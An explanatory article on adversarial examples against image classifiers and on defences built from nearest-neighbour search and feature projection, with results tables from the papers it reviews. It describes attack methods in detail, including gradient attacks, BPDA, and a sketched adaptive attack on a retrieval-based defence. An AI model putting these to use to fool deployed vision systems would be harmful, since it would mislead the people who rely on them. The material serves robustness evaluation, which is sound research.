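# Nearest-Neighbour and Feature-Space Projection Defences Against Adversarial Examples

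## What is an adversarial example, and why might nearby training data help?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The input is usually a photograph. A neural network labels the original correctly, but when an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, the network gives the altered picture a wrong label, often with high confidence. One family of the many proposed defences uses stored training images. Some of these defences find training images that resemble the input, then either let them vote on the label or replace the input with a blend of them. Others train the network on such blends beforehand.

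Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection, and searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label. They got AlexNet to label a series of different pictures "ostrich". On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the changes averaged about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise has no such effect. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the digits were hardly readable, but the network still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

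### The attacker's problem and the budget

Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label and minimised the change. Most later work fixes the size of the change and maximises the error. Write f for the classifier, x for the image, y for its true label, δ for the perturbation, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the right label. The attacker then solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

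while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Here ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖·‖ fixes how one measures size. The loss is only a stand-in for the attacker's real aim, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set out: the attack succeeds once the class with the highest score is no longer y.

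Most papers use one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use the customary budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes. Each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and all the values may change at once. For ImageNet photographs, they use 4/255.

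The l2 norm is the straight-line length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A limit on this length lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly. Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, divide the perturbation's length by the image's length and run their main comparison at a ratio of 0.06. If an image's typical pixel value is half of full brightness, this ratio allows a typical change of 3% of the full range, again about 8 steps out of 255.

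A robust accuracy therefore means little without its norm and ε. Training against one norm does not carry over well to another. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out this limit for networks trained on l-infinity perturbations in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

### From a single gradient step to AutoAttack

To solve the maximisation an attacker normally uses the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step:

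x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attack changes every input value by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. A linear model shows why such a small step can work. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m, the step changes that sum by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the l-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε. In the best-known example, each value of a panda photograph changes by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, and the network GoogLeNet then labels the panda a gibbon.

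Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times at a smaller size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

When a step leads outside the budget, the operation Π projects the point back to the nearest one in the set of allowed perturbations. Some defences use a different projection, onto training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The final losses clustered tightly, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

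PGD can still fail badly, which Croce and Hein attribute to its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the right label a probability close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. For one CIFAR-10 defence, dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant, which changes no decision, gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no parameters for the tester to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when the outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, is also a white-box attack. The fourth, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries to the model and no gradients. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two of more than 50 published models,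 and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Xie and colleagues note that it often takes longer to run than the model took to train.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training picks the network's weights θ to make the average loss small; adversarial training makes the average *worst-case* loss small:

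minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Goodfellow and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with FGSM and gave clean and altered images equal weight, which cut the error on FGSM examples of MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead and reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Adversarial training requires more computation than ordinary training because every step includes an attack. When Athalye and colleagues examined a set of defences a year later, it was one of the few whose claims they could not refute, and it has been the standard comparison for other defences since.

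### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, its weights and the defence. Papers define the other terms differently. Dubey and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker with access to neither the model nor the defence, while Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, use it for one who can observe only the model's outputs. "Grey-box" covers anything in between. In the experiments of Dubey and colleagues, the grey-box attacker crafts images on the same classifier that the defence uses, but doesn't know there is a defence. For Zhao and Cho (2018), in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, the grey-box attacker has the whole system except the search engine and its stored examples. To avoid redefining the terms again, Athalye and colleagues listed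 what an attacker might have: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness at test time, and query access to the model. For nearest-neighbour defences, the list should also include the stored examples and the network that computes features for the search.

An attacker without access to a model can still fool it, because adversarial examples transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues found that many examples made for one network also fooled others, including networks trained on entirely separate data. A black-box attacker can therefore craft images on a surrogate network and send them to the target network.

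In an adaptive attack, the attacker not only has access to the finished defence but designs the attack around how it works. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) requires such attacks and treats their result as an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack may succeed where one has failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated. A good score on the automated AutoAttack test is therefore weak evidence for a defence with unusual parts.

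### Features and nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier (kNN) stores labelled examples instead of learning weights. To classify a new input, it measures the distance to each stored example and assigns the most common label among the k closest, so its predictions depend on how distance is measured.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are. It compares each pixel with the one at the same position in the other image, independently of the rest, so two photographs of one object from different angles can be far apart. Conversely, blurring an image changes its appearance a lot but moves it only a small distance in l2, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) observe in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*.

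Most defences in this family measure distance between features instead. A network computes its answer in layers, and the feature of an input at a given layer is the vector that layer outputs, often written φ(x). To classify well, the network has to map each class to vectors that its last layer can separate from those of other classes, and this brings images with shared content closer together even where their pixels differ. Szegedy and colleagues found that meaning lies in the vector as a whole, since random directions in feature space picked out images with as much in common as single coordinates did.

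The best direct evidence on distance comes from Zhang and colleagues, who collected 484,000 judgements in which a person saw a small image patch with two distorted versions and chose the closer one. Distances between deep features predicted the choices far better than the standard formulas did. Features from an untrained network did much worse, so the architecture alone does not explain the result. The researchers used patches only 64 pixels wide to focus on low-level similarity, so the experiment is more direct evidence about visual likeness than about shared category. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) later questioned whether matching human judgements requires deep features, and proposed a metric without them.

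Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that feature distance cannot be a faithful measure of similarity if two images that nobody can tell apart fall into different classes in the network's representation. Feature distances work well on natural images but go wrong on inputs that an attacker constructs. A defence that searches by features therefore depends on the perturbation changing the label more than it changes the neighbours.

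### The off-manifold hypothesis

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in 3,072-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space looks like static. Researchers commonly assume that natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold, and that changing things like pose or lighting moves an image along it.

Most of these defences rest on the hypothesis that adversarial perturbations push an image off the manifold of natural images. Dubey and colleagues say that no physical process could have produced the altered image. Zhao and Cho argue that a network should fail on off-manifold images because it never encounters such images in training, so nothing constrains its behaviour on them. If both claims hold, moving the input back to the manifold before classifying it should remove the perturbation. Nobody has an equation for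 the manifold, so the defences use stored images as a sample of it and look for the ones nearest the input.

Even if the hypothesis holds, that remedy works only if the search returns neighbours of the right class despite the attacker's changes to the input, and the store is dense enough that the nearest examples are good stand-ins for the image. Zhao and Cho concede in a footnote that the approximation may be better in some regions than in others. They also accept that some adversarial examples lie *on* the manifold, between the training points, where projection would leave them unchanged.

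*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, lists this explanation beside several rivals. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" that random sampling hardly ever hits. Others attributed them to a form of overfitting involving directions in which the training data vary little. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the way a network adds up many tiny changes, a linear explanation that does not depend on whether the altered image has left the manifold.

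### Gradient masking and substitute gradients

A defence can also appear robust because it hides useful gradients from the attack, which is called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attacker's usual method fails to find them. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes: an operation with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so long that their gradients vanish or explode. They consider it suspicious if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, if random search succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, or if accuracy stays above zero when there is no limit on the size of the perturbation.

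For operations without a usable derivative their answer is backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose the defence first applies some clean-up step g and then the ordinary classifier f, so that the output is f(g(x)). The attacker runs g as it is on the way forward. When computing the gradient on the way back, the attacker puts a smooth substitute in its place. If g returns something close to its input, the identity function will do:

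gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x)

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps, but it still finds adversarial examples. The attack must keep the real g in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues tested this on PixelDefend, a defence that uses a generative model to move images back towards the data manifold. When they used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed. When they used it only in the backward pass, they cut PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%, from the 46% its designers had reported, at an l-infinity budget of 0.031. Of the nine defences they studied from one 2018 conference, seven relied on masked gradients; they broke six of these completely and one partially.

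Nearest-neighbour search is not differentiable. A small change to the input usually leaves the list of neighbours the same, but a slightly larger one can abruptly replace one neighbour with another. A vote among the neighbours therefore has zero gradient almost everywhere and changes abruptly elsewhere. Sitawarin (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, notes that most existing attacks cannot run on such models, which makes the models particularly hard to evaluate. Zhao and Cho wrote that the non-differentiable search engine probably added to their system's robustness against white-box attacks. Work by Athalye and colleagues, published the same year as Zhao and Cho's, suggests that non-differentiability is instead a reason to be cautious about such claims of robustness.

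Attackers can find a substitute for the neighbour search without much difficulty. The attack in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) replaces the hard choice of neighbours with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that smoothly reduces an example's influence as its distance grows, so that the attack can use gradient descent. For defences that project the input onto its neighbours, the identity function may be enough, because it is a suitable substitute when the projection lies close to the input's own features, as a good projection does.

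## How does a network project an input onto the convex hull of its neighbours?

The convex hull of a set of vectors contains every weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For two vectors it is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a filled triangle. Zhao and Cho built a network whose final classifier receives a point in the convex hull of the features of K similar stored images, instead of the features of the input image. K was 5 or 10 in their experiments. If an attacker has pushed the input off the data manifold, the classifier should still receive a combination of features from natural images.

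### From image to label

The network has two feature extractors. The first, φ′, is an ordinary trained network without its final layers. It serves only the search, and its weights stay fixed. The second, φ, computes the features that go to the classifier g. An input x passes through five steps:

1. The search engine computes φ′(x) and returns the K stored images x₁, …, x_K for which ‖φ′(x) − φ′(x_k)‖² is smallest.
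2. The network computes φ(x_k) for each of them. These K vectors are the corners of the hull.
3. It scores each neighbour against the input: β_k = φ(x_k)ᵀ U φ(x), where U is a matrix of trained weights.
4. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one: α_k = exp(β_k) / Σⱼ exp(βⱼ).
5. The classifier g labels the weighted average P(x) = Σ α_k φ(x_k).

Steps 3 and 4 are an attention mechanism, which researchers had earlier developed for machine translation. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the average P(x) is a vector of 256 numbers. Zhao and Cho trained φ, U and g together from scratch on these two datasets. On ImageNet they used one fixed extractor for both jobs, which shortened training. They stored the training set for CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) and ImageNet (1.3 million), and a separate set of 531,000 images for SVHN. An approximate search compresses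 the features at random and then uses hashing to find similar ones.

The input affects the result only by determining which neighbours the search returns and how they are weighted. As long as the neighbours stay the same, an attacker can only move P(x) within one hull. If all K neighbours belong to the right class and g classifies every point in the hull correctly, the attack fails. The attacker must therefore either change the neighbours or find a point in the hull that g misclassifies.

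### Attention is not a nearest-point projection

Zhao and Cho call steps 3 to 5 a "trainable projection". An exact projection returns the point of the hull closest to the input's features, but attention generally returns a different point. For example, let the neighbours' features be (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), let the input's features be (2,0), and let U be the identity matrix, so that each score is a plain dot product. The scores are 2, 0 and 2, and their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 7.39. Dividing each exponential by their total, 15.78, gives the attention weights in the table, which also shows the results of exact projection onto the hull and onto the span.

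| Operation | Weights on (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Result | Distance from (2,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest point of the hull | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Attention | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 | (0.94, 0.53) | 1.19 |
| Closest point of the span | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |

Attention misses the closest point because a dot product does not measure distance. The neighbours (1,0) and (1,1) both score 2, although (1,0) is closer to the input. Multiplying U by a large number does not break the tie. The weight on (0,1) approaches zero, and the result approaches (1, 0.5). A different U could favour (1,0), but training adjusts U to improve classification, not to shorten the distance. Attention also moves points that are already in the hull. With the same U, an input at (1,1) ends up at about (0.79, 0.79), whereas an exact projection would not move it. A guarantee proved for nearest-point projection therefore doesn't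 automatically apply to this network.

Zhao and Cho chose attention because they considered exact projection computationally infeasible when features have hundreds of dimensions. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because the unknowns are the K neighbour weights, so the projection is a quadratic program of roughly size K however long the feature vectors are. Vincent and Bengio had already computed exact distances to the convex hull of neighbours in *K-Local Hyperplane and Convex Distance Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, and they expected the search for neighbours to take most of the time. A better argument for attention is that it has simple derivatives, so ordinary training can tune the features and the weighting together.

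The span fails in the opposite way, because in the example it returns the input unchanged, including anything an attacker has added. Vincent and Bengio note that once there are as many neighbours as dimensions, linear combinations of them can produce any pattern, "including nonsensical ones". Projecting onto the span of ten neighbours in 256 dimensions would still remove the input's components in most directions. But the weights can be arbitrarily large, so the result can lie far from any real image, whereas points in the hull stay between the neighbours for any K.

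Vincent and Bengio saw this effect on unaltered digits. They assigned each MNIST digit to the class whose nearby examples had the closest convex hull. They also tried replacing the hull with a flat surface through the examples, where weights can be negative but must still sum to one. When K was large, the flat surface did poorly unless they penalised large weights, while the hull was hardly affected. At their best settings, the hull and the penalised surface had error rates of 1.46% and 1.26%, compared with 2.95% for ordinary kNN. They tested no attacks, so these results support the hull as a description of the data but do not directly measure robustness.

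### Local mixup

A point inside the hull helps only if g labels it correctly, but ordinary training exposes g to only one point of the hull per input, the one that attention selects. *Retrieval as a defense mechanism against adversarial examples in convolutional neural networks*, a short workshop abstract by Zhao, Li and Cho, presented the first version of the method, which relied on g behaving well on every weighted average of nearby training examples. They conceded that their results contradicted this assumption and called for a learning algorithm that would make it true.

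Local mixup is that algorithm. Ordinary mixup trains a network on averages of randomly chosen pairs of examples. Local mixup averages the K neighbours of one input, in feature space, with random weights:

features: Σ α_k φ(x_k)  label: Σ α_k y_k

Here y_k is the neighbour's label, written as a vector with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere. If the random weights on neighbours labelled "cat" add up to 0.7 and those on "dog" to 0.3, the target is 70% cat and 30% dog. This discourages sudden jumps in g across the hull that an attacker could use. Training alternates between steps on the usual classification loss and steps on these mixtures.

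Zhao and Cho draw the weights uniformly from all possible sets of weights. One way to do this is to cut the interval from 0 to 1 at K − 1 random places and use the lengths of the K pieces. Such weights seldom favour one neighbour strongly. The largest averages 0.46 for K = 5 and 0.29 for K = 10, so local mixup trains g much more in the middle of the hull than near its corners. However, attention can put nearly all the weight on one neighbour, in which case g receives a point close to a corner.

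### Two kinds of attack, and what the budgets mean

Zhao and Cho tested the network against two attacks. In the direct attack, their grey-box setting, the attacker lacks only the search engine and its stored images. In the retrieval attack, the attacker has the search features φ′ and an ordinary classifier g′ trained on them. The attacker crafts images that fool g′(φ′(x)), hoping the disturbed features will also lead the search to the wrong neighbours.

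They ran five attacks from a public library, including FGSM and an iterative version of it. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and L-BFGS does something similar with a stronger general-purpose optimiser. Boundary needs only the model's decisions. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original.

Their budgets are hard to compare with those in other work. What they call a normalised L2 distance is in fact squared and averaged:

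d = ‖δ‖₂² / (n · r²)

where n is the number of values in the image and r is the range of those values. When pixels run from 0 to 1, the ordinary l2 length of the perturbation is √(n·d). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so d = 8 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to √0.246, or about 0.50. On an ImageNet image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the same d would be an l2 length of about 3.5.

The square root of d gives the typical change per value. For d = 8 × 10⁻⁵ this is 0.009, a little over 2 of the 255 brightness steps. FGSM changes all values by the same amount, so its largest CIFAR-10 budget, d = 4 × 10⁻⁴, is an l-infinity change of about 5/255. The CIFAR-10 tests therefore stay below the 8/255 that later work treats as standard, which corresponds to a d of about 10 × 10⁻⁴.

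### Results under the retrieval attack

Zhao and Cho's accuracy curves for the direct attack show that the retrieval network was more accurate than an ordinary network under all five attacks on all three datasets. On the two small-image datasets, it was most robust to DeepFool and Boundary and least robust to L-BFGS. They published exact figures for the retrieval attack, and the table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent at the largest budget for each attack.

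| CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM, l2 ≈ 1.11 | Iterative FGSM, l2 ≈ 0.50 | DeepFool, l2 ≈ 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.15 | 4.22 | 2.59 | 0.34 |
| K = 5 | 72.57 | 24.55 | 45.46 | 60.96 |
| K = 5, local mixup | 75.60 | 28.11 | 48.12 | 63.55 |
| K = 10 | 79.52 | 33.77 | 55.27 | 71.14 |
| K = 10, local mixup | 80.80 | 33.47 | 54.36 | 71.26 |

The SVHN images have the same size, but the budgets were larger.

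| SVHN | Clean | FGSM, l2 ≈ 1.57 | Iterative FGSM, l2 ≈ 0.78 | DeepFool, l2 ≈ 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.48 | 21.61 | 11.17 | 4.28 |
| K = 5 | 90.78 | 39.44 | 63.41 | 80.55 |
| K = 5, local mixup | 91.64 | 43.73 | 65.75 | 82.43 |
| K = 10 | 92.19 | 37.73 | 62.70 | 82.21 |
| K = 10, local mixup | 92.49 | 43.49 | 65.50 | 84.10 |

The defence lowers clean accuracy in every case. With ten neighbours and local mixup, accuracy falls by about 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on SVHN. Some loss is expected because an average of other images can't preserve all the information in the input.

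Going from five neighbours to ten recovers much of the lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 7 points without local mixup and 5 with it. Robust accuracy there also rises by 5 to 10 points. On SVHN the extra neighbours make little difference, which Zhao and Cho attribute to house numbers varying less than general objects do. In the workshop experiments on SVHN, more neighbours lowered accuracy under strong attacks. At the largest budget for iterative FGSM, Zhao and colleagues measured 26.4% accuracy with five neighbours and 18.4% with ten. Using more neighbours therefore recovers clean accuracy fairly reliably, but it takes more computation and doesn't reliably improve robustness.

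Local mixup helps most when K, the number of neighbours, is small. On CIFAR-10 with five neighbours, it adds about 3 points on clean images and about as much under attack. With ten neighbours, it adds 1.3 points on clean images and has no clear effect under attack, where two of the three figures fall slightly. Zhao and Cho suggest the benefit shrinks because mixup has to cover 45 pairs of neighbours instead of 10. The SVHN results don't fit this explanation very well, because local mixup with ten neighbours still adds almost 6 points against FGSM.

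The ImageNet experiments tested only ten neighbours with local mixup, and counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the top five guesses. Clean accuracy fell from 88.98% to 77.68%. Under iterative FGSM, the defended network's accuracy was 77.28% at a perturbation l2 length of about 1.2 and 64.97% at 1.7, but only 17.67% at 2.5, where the typical change per value is still less than 2 brightness steps. The ordinary network was below 10% at all three lengths, so the gain is large but covers a narrow range of perturbation lengths.

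On ImageNet, Zhao and Cho list an accuracy of 20.17% for FGSM at d = 10⁻⁴ in their table, but write in the text that accuracy drops "from 77.68 down to 0.20". The text probably gives the table's figure as a fraction, since an accuracy of 0.20% would make no sense next to the 17.40% and 14.70% that they list for larger budgets. Even 20.17% is only 5 points above the ordinary network's 15%.

### How strong were these attacks?

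DeepFool is the strongest of the three attacks against the ordinary network and the weakest against the retrieval network. On SVHN at an l2 length of 0.78, the ordinary network's accuracy is 42% under FGSM, 11% under iterative FGSM and 4% under DeepFool. With ten neighbours and local mixup, the retrieval network's accuracy is 69%, 66% and 84%. A larger budget also hardly improves DeepFool against the retrieval network. On ImageNet, quadrupling the budget in squared units lowers the network's accuracy only from 35.74% to 35.71%. Athalye and colleagues list the failure of a larger budget to increase an attack's success as one sign that the attack is not working properly.

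The scores are probably flat because DeepFool stops as soon as it changes the label given by the network it is attacking. In the retrieval attack that network is g′(φ′(x)), and DeepFool can fool an ordinary network on nearly every ImageNet image at the smallest budget. It then leaves the rest of its budget unused, even though the retrieval network may still label the image correctly. The scores therefore measure how well the retrieval network classifies images that only just fool another network.

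This also makes the comparison with the ordinary network uneven. The ordinary network's near-zero scores suggest that the attacks were optimised directly against it, while the retrieval network was tested on images made for a different classifier. A fairer control would be a second ordinary network, trained separately and tested on the same images. Zhao and Cho report no such control, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the projection and how much from adversarial examples transferring imperfectly between networks.

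There is some evidence that the neighbour search itself improves robustness. Zhao and Cho show the neighbours retrieved for an ImageNet photograph of a fish before and after an attack. The species change, but most of the pictures still contain fish. They attribute most of the network's robustness to this stability. They also suggest that invisible changes to an image would rarely disturb a search on raw pixels, though such a search would be less accurate on clean images. The fish example illustrates the mechanism, but the attacker was not trying to retrieve pictures of any particular subject.

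### The 2019 version

*Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks against Adversarial Examples* (Zhao and Cho, 2019) keeps the network and the three sets of results, including the mismatch between 20.17 and 0.20. It adds two attacks, PGD and CW, and a randomised form of the defence. CW is an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner that Zhao and Cho considered the strongest available. The randomised defence retrieves many more than K neighbours and forms the hull from K of them chosen at random.

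In the direct scenario, CW was effective against the retrieval network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and randomisation restored much of the robustness. On ImageNet, the randomised version did worse as the attack grew stronger. Randomness can mask gradients, and Athalye and colleagues counter this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Zhao and Cho describe no attack that does this, so the benefit of randomisation remains in doubt.

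Zhao and Cho also compared the network with other defences on ImageNet under PGD, again in the direct scenario, with a perturbation of up to 6% of the image's l2 length. For an image of medium brightness, this is nearly five times the largest perturbation in the iterative FGSM tests. The retrieval network scored 60.2% on clean images and 25.9% under attack, or 28.4% under attack with randomisation. An ordinary network scored 69.5% on clean images and 3.1% under attack. Three defences that transform the input image did better under attack, scoring 32.5% to 41.5%. Zhao and Cho say their network could be combined with such transformations, but left that to future work. Dubey and colleagues, who thank Zhao for code support, list the same 25.9% in their own comparison.

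### The attack that is missing

None of the three papers reports an experiment that optimises an image against the search and the projection together. The direct attack leaves out the search, and the retrieval attack leaves out attention and the final classifier. In 2018 Zhao and Cho said they believed that the search engine's lack of derivatives adds to robustness. In 2019 they stated this as fact, but they ran no experiment that separates its effect from that of the projection.

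The defence also relies on the assumption that the stored images are hidden, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet these are the training sets, which anyone can download. An attacker who also has φ′, as in the retrieval attack, could build a close copy of the search engine.

The full attack needs a substitute only for the choice of neighbours, because everything after the search is differentiable. The attacker could pick a group of stored images from a wrong class whose search features are fairly close to the input's, then adjust the pixels to bring φ′(x + δ) closer to that group while raising the final classifier's loss. Running the real search every few steps would show which neighbours the network now retrieves. Once most of them come from the wrong class, projecting onto the hull helps the attacker, because g then receives an average of mostly wrong-class features.

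Researchers have built similar attacks on classifiers that take the label directly from the neighbours. Sitawarin's attack moves inputs towards chosen training examples and updates the choice as it proceeds. *AdvKnn* (2019) approximates the choice of neighbours with a differentiable block to obtain gradients. Only the designers of Zhao and Cho's network appear to have published attacks on it, so its reported accuracies are upper bounds on its accuracy under attack that have not been independently tested.

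## What happens when the neighbours are classified instead of the input?

Zhao and Cho's network still uses the input's own features to decide how much each neighbour counts. A simpler design uses the input only to select the neighbours, then takes its answer from their known labels or from a network's predictions for them. An attacker can change the result only by changing which neighbours the search returns.

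### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors: a vote at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, hold a vote among neighbours at every layer of an ordinary trained network. They reason that an altered picture of a panda starts out in the right class but ends up as, say, a "school bus" at the last layer, so some layer in between must have moved it. Searching only the last layer would return buses, but the neighbours at earlier layers should still be mostly pandas.

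The method, DkNN for short, stores the output of every layer for every training example. It then handles a new input x in four steps:

1. At each layer, it finds the k training examples whose outputs point in the most similar direction to the output for x. Hashing keeps this search fast.
2. For each possible label j, it counts the neighbours, over all layers together, that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity α(x, j).
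3. It compares α(x, j) with the same count for a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that played no part in training. For these examples, j is the true label. The value p_j(x) is the share of calibration examples whose count is at least as high as α(x, j).
4. It returns the label with the highest p_j. That highest value is the prediction's credibility, and 1 minus the second-highest value is its confidence.

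In a small example, a network has three layers, k is 5, and the ten calibration images have counts of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 7 and 9. Each new input has 15 neighbours, all of which show cats or dogs.

| Input | Cats | Dogs | p(cat) | p(dog) | Label | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat picture | 14 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | cat | 0.7 | 1 |
| Cat picture after a weak attack | 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | cat | 0.2 | 1 |
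| Cat picture after a strong attack | 6 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | dog | 0.2 | 0.9 |

For the ordinary picture, one neighbour has a label other than "cat". Seven of the ten calibration counts are 1 or higher, so p(cat) is 0.7. Fourteen neighbours have a label other than "dog", and no calibration count is that high, so p(dog) is 0. The strong attack does change the label, but the credibility of 0.2 is a warning that few calibration images had so little support from their neighbours. Confidence stays at 0.9 because it depends only on the runner-up label's p-value. Papernot and McDaniel also measured high confidence on most inputs and rely mainly on credibility.

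Except in ties, the predicted label is the most common one among all the neighbours. Calibration doesn't change this, because p_j cannot rise as more neighbours disagree with label j, but it does give credibility a scale with a known meaning. If ordinary inputs resemble the calibration set, a defender who rejects everything with a credibility below 0.1 will reject at most about 10% of ordinary inputs.

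### How well the layer-by-layer vote worked

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes. They set k to 75 and took 750 or 850 images from each test set for calibration. The attacks in the table target the plain network and do not take the neighbours into account. The l-infinity budgets for the two FGSM attacks were 0.25 on MNIST, 0.05 on SVHN and 0.1 on GTSRB. Accuracy is in per cent.

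| | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network | 99.2 | 27.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MNIST, DkNN | 99.1 | 54.9 | 16.8 | 94.4 |
| SVHN, network | 90.6 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| SVHN, DkNN | 90.9 | 28.6 | 17.9 | 80.5 |
| GTSRB, network | 93.4 | 12.3 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| GTSRB, DkNN | 93.6 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 |

The vote barely reduces clean accuracy. It recovers most of the true labels under CW but few under iterative FGSM. CW looks for a small perturbation, and in these tests it did not need to go further once the wrong label was barely ahead. Fewer neighbours then have the wrong label, which Papernot and McDaniel think probably explains the high recovery rate under CW. They suspect that iterative FGSM gives the image some real characteristics of the wrong class.

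Most wrong answers had low credibility. On GTSRB, credibility was below 0.5 for most adversarial examples, whereas the plain network often gave its wrong label a probability above 0.9 under the two FGSM attacks. But rejecting every input with credibility below 0.5 could also reject up to half of the ordinary inputs. Papernot and McDaniel plot the credibilities but set no threshold, so it is unclear how many attacks a defender could catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

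Credibility was also low for inputs unrelated to the task. When the MNIST network was given pictures of letters, credibility averaged 6%, while the plain network's top probability averaged 33%. For CIFAR-10 pictures given to the SVHN network, the figures were 15% and 52%. Credibility therefore works as a general check on unfamiliar inputs, which is easier than catching inputs that an attacker has designed to look familiar.

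### The designers' own adaptive attack

Papernot and McDaniel also attacked DkNN with knowledge of how it works. They assumed the attacker had the training set, so that the result would not depend on secrecy. For each image, the attacker picks a guide, the image from another class whose first-layer output is most similar. The attack then changes the pixels to bring the image's first-layer output as close as possible to the guide's:

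minimise ‖f₁(x + δ) − f₁(guide)‖ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

If the first layer now returns neighbours of the wrong class, the later layers should too. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3 and 70.0% of SVHN images at ε = 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel argue that the successful images were ambiguous or actually showed the wrong digit, and so would have misled a person too. They count DkNN as robust to the adaptive attacks they considered.

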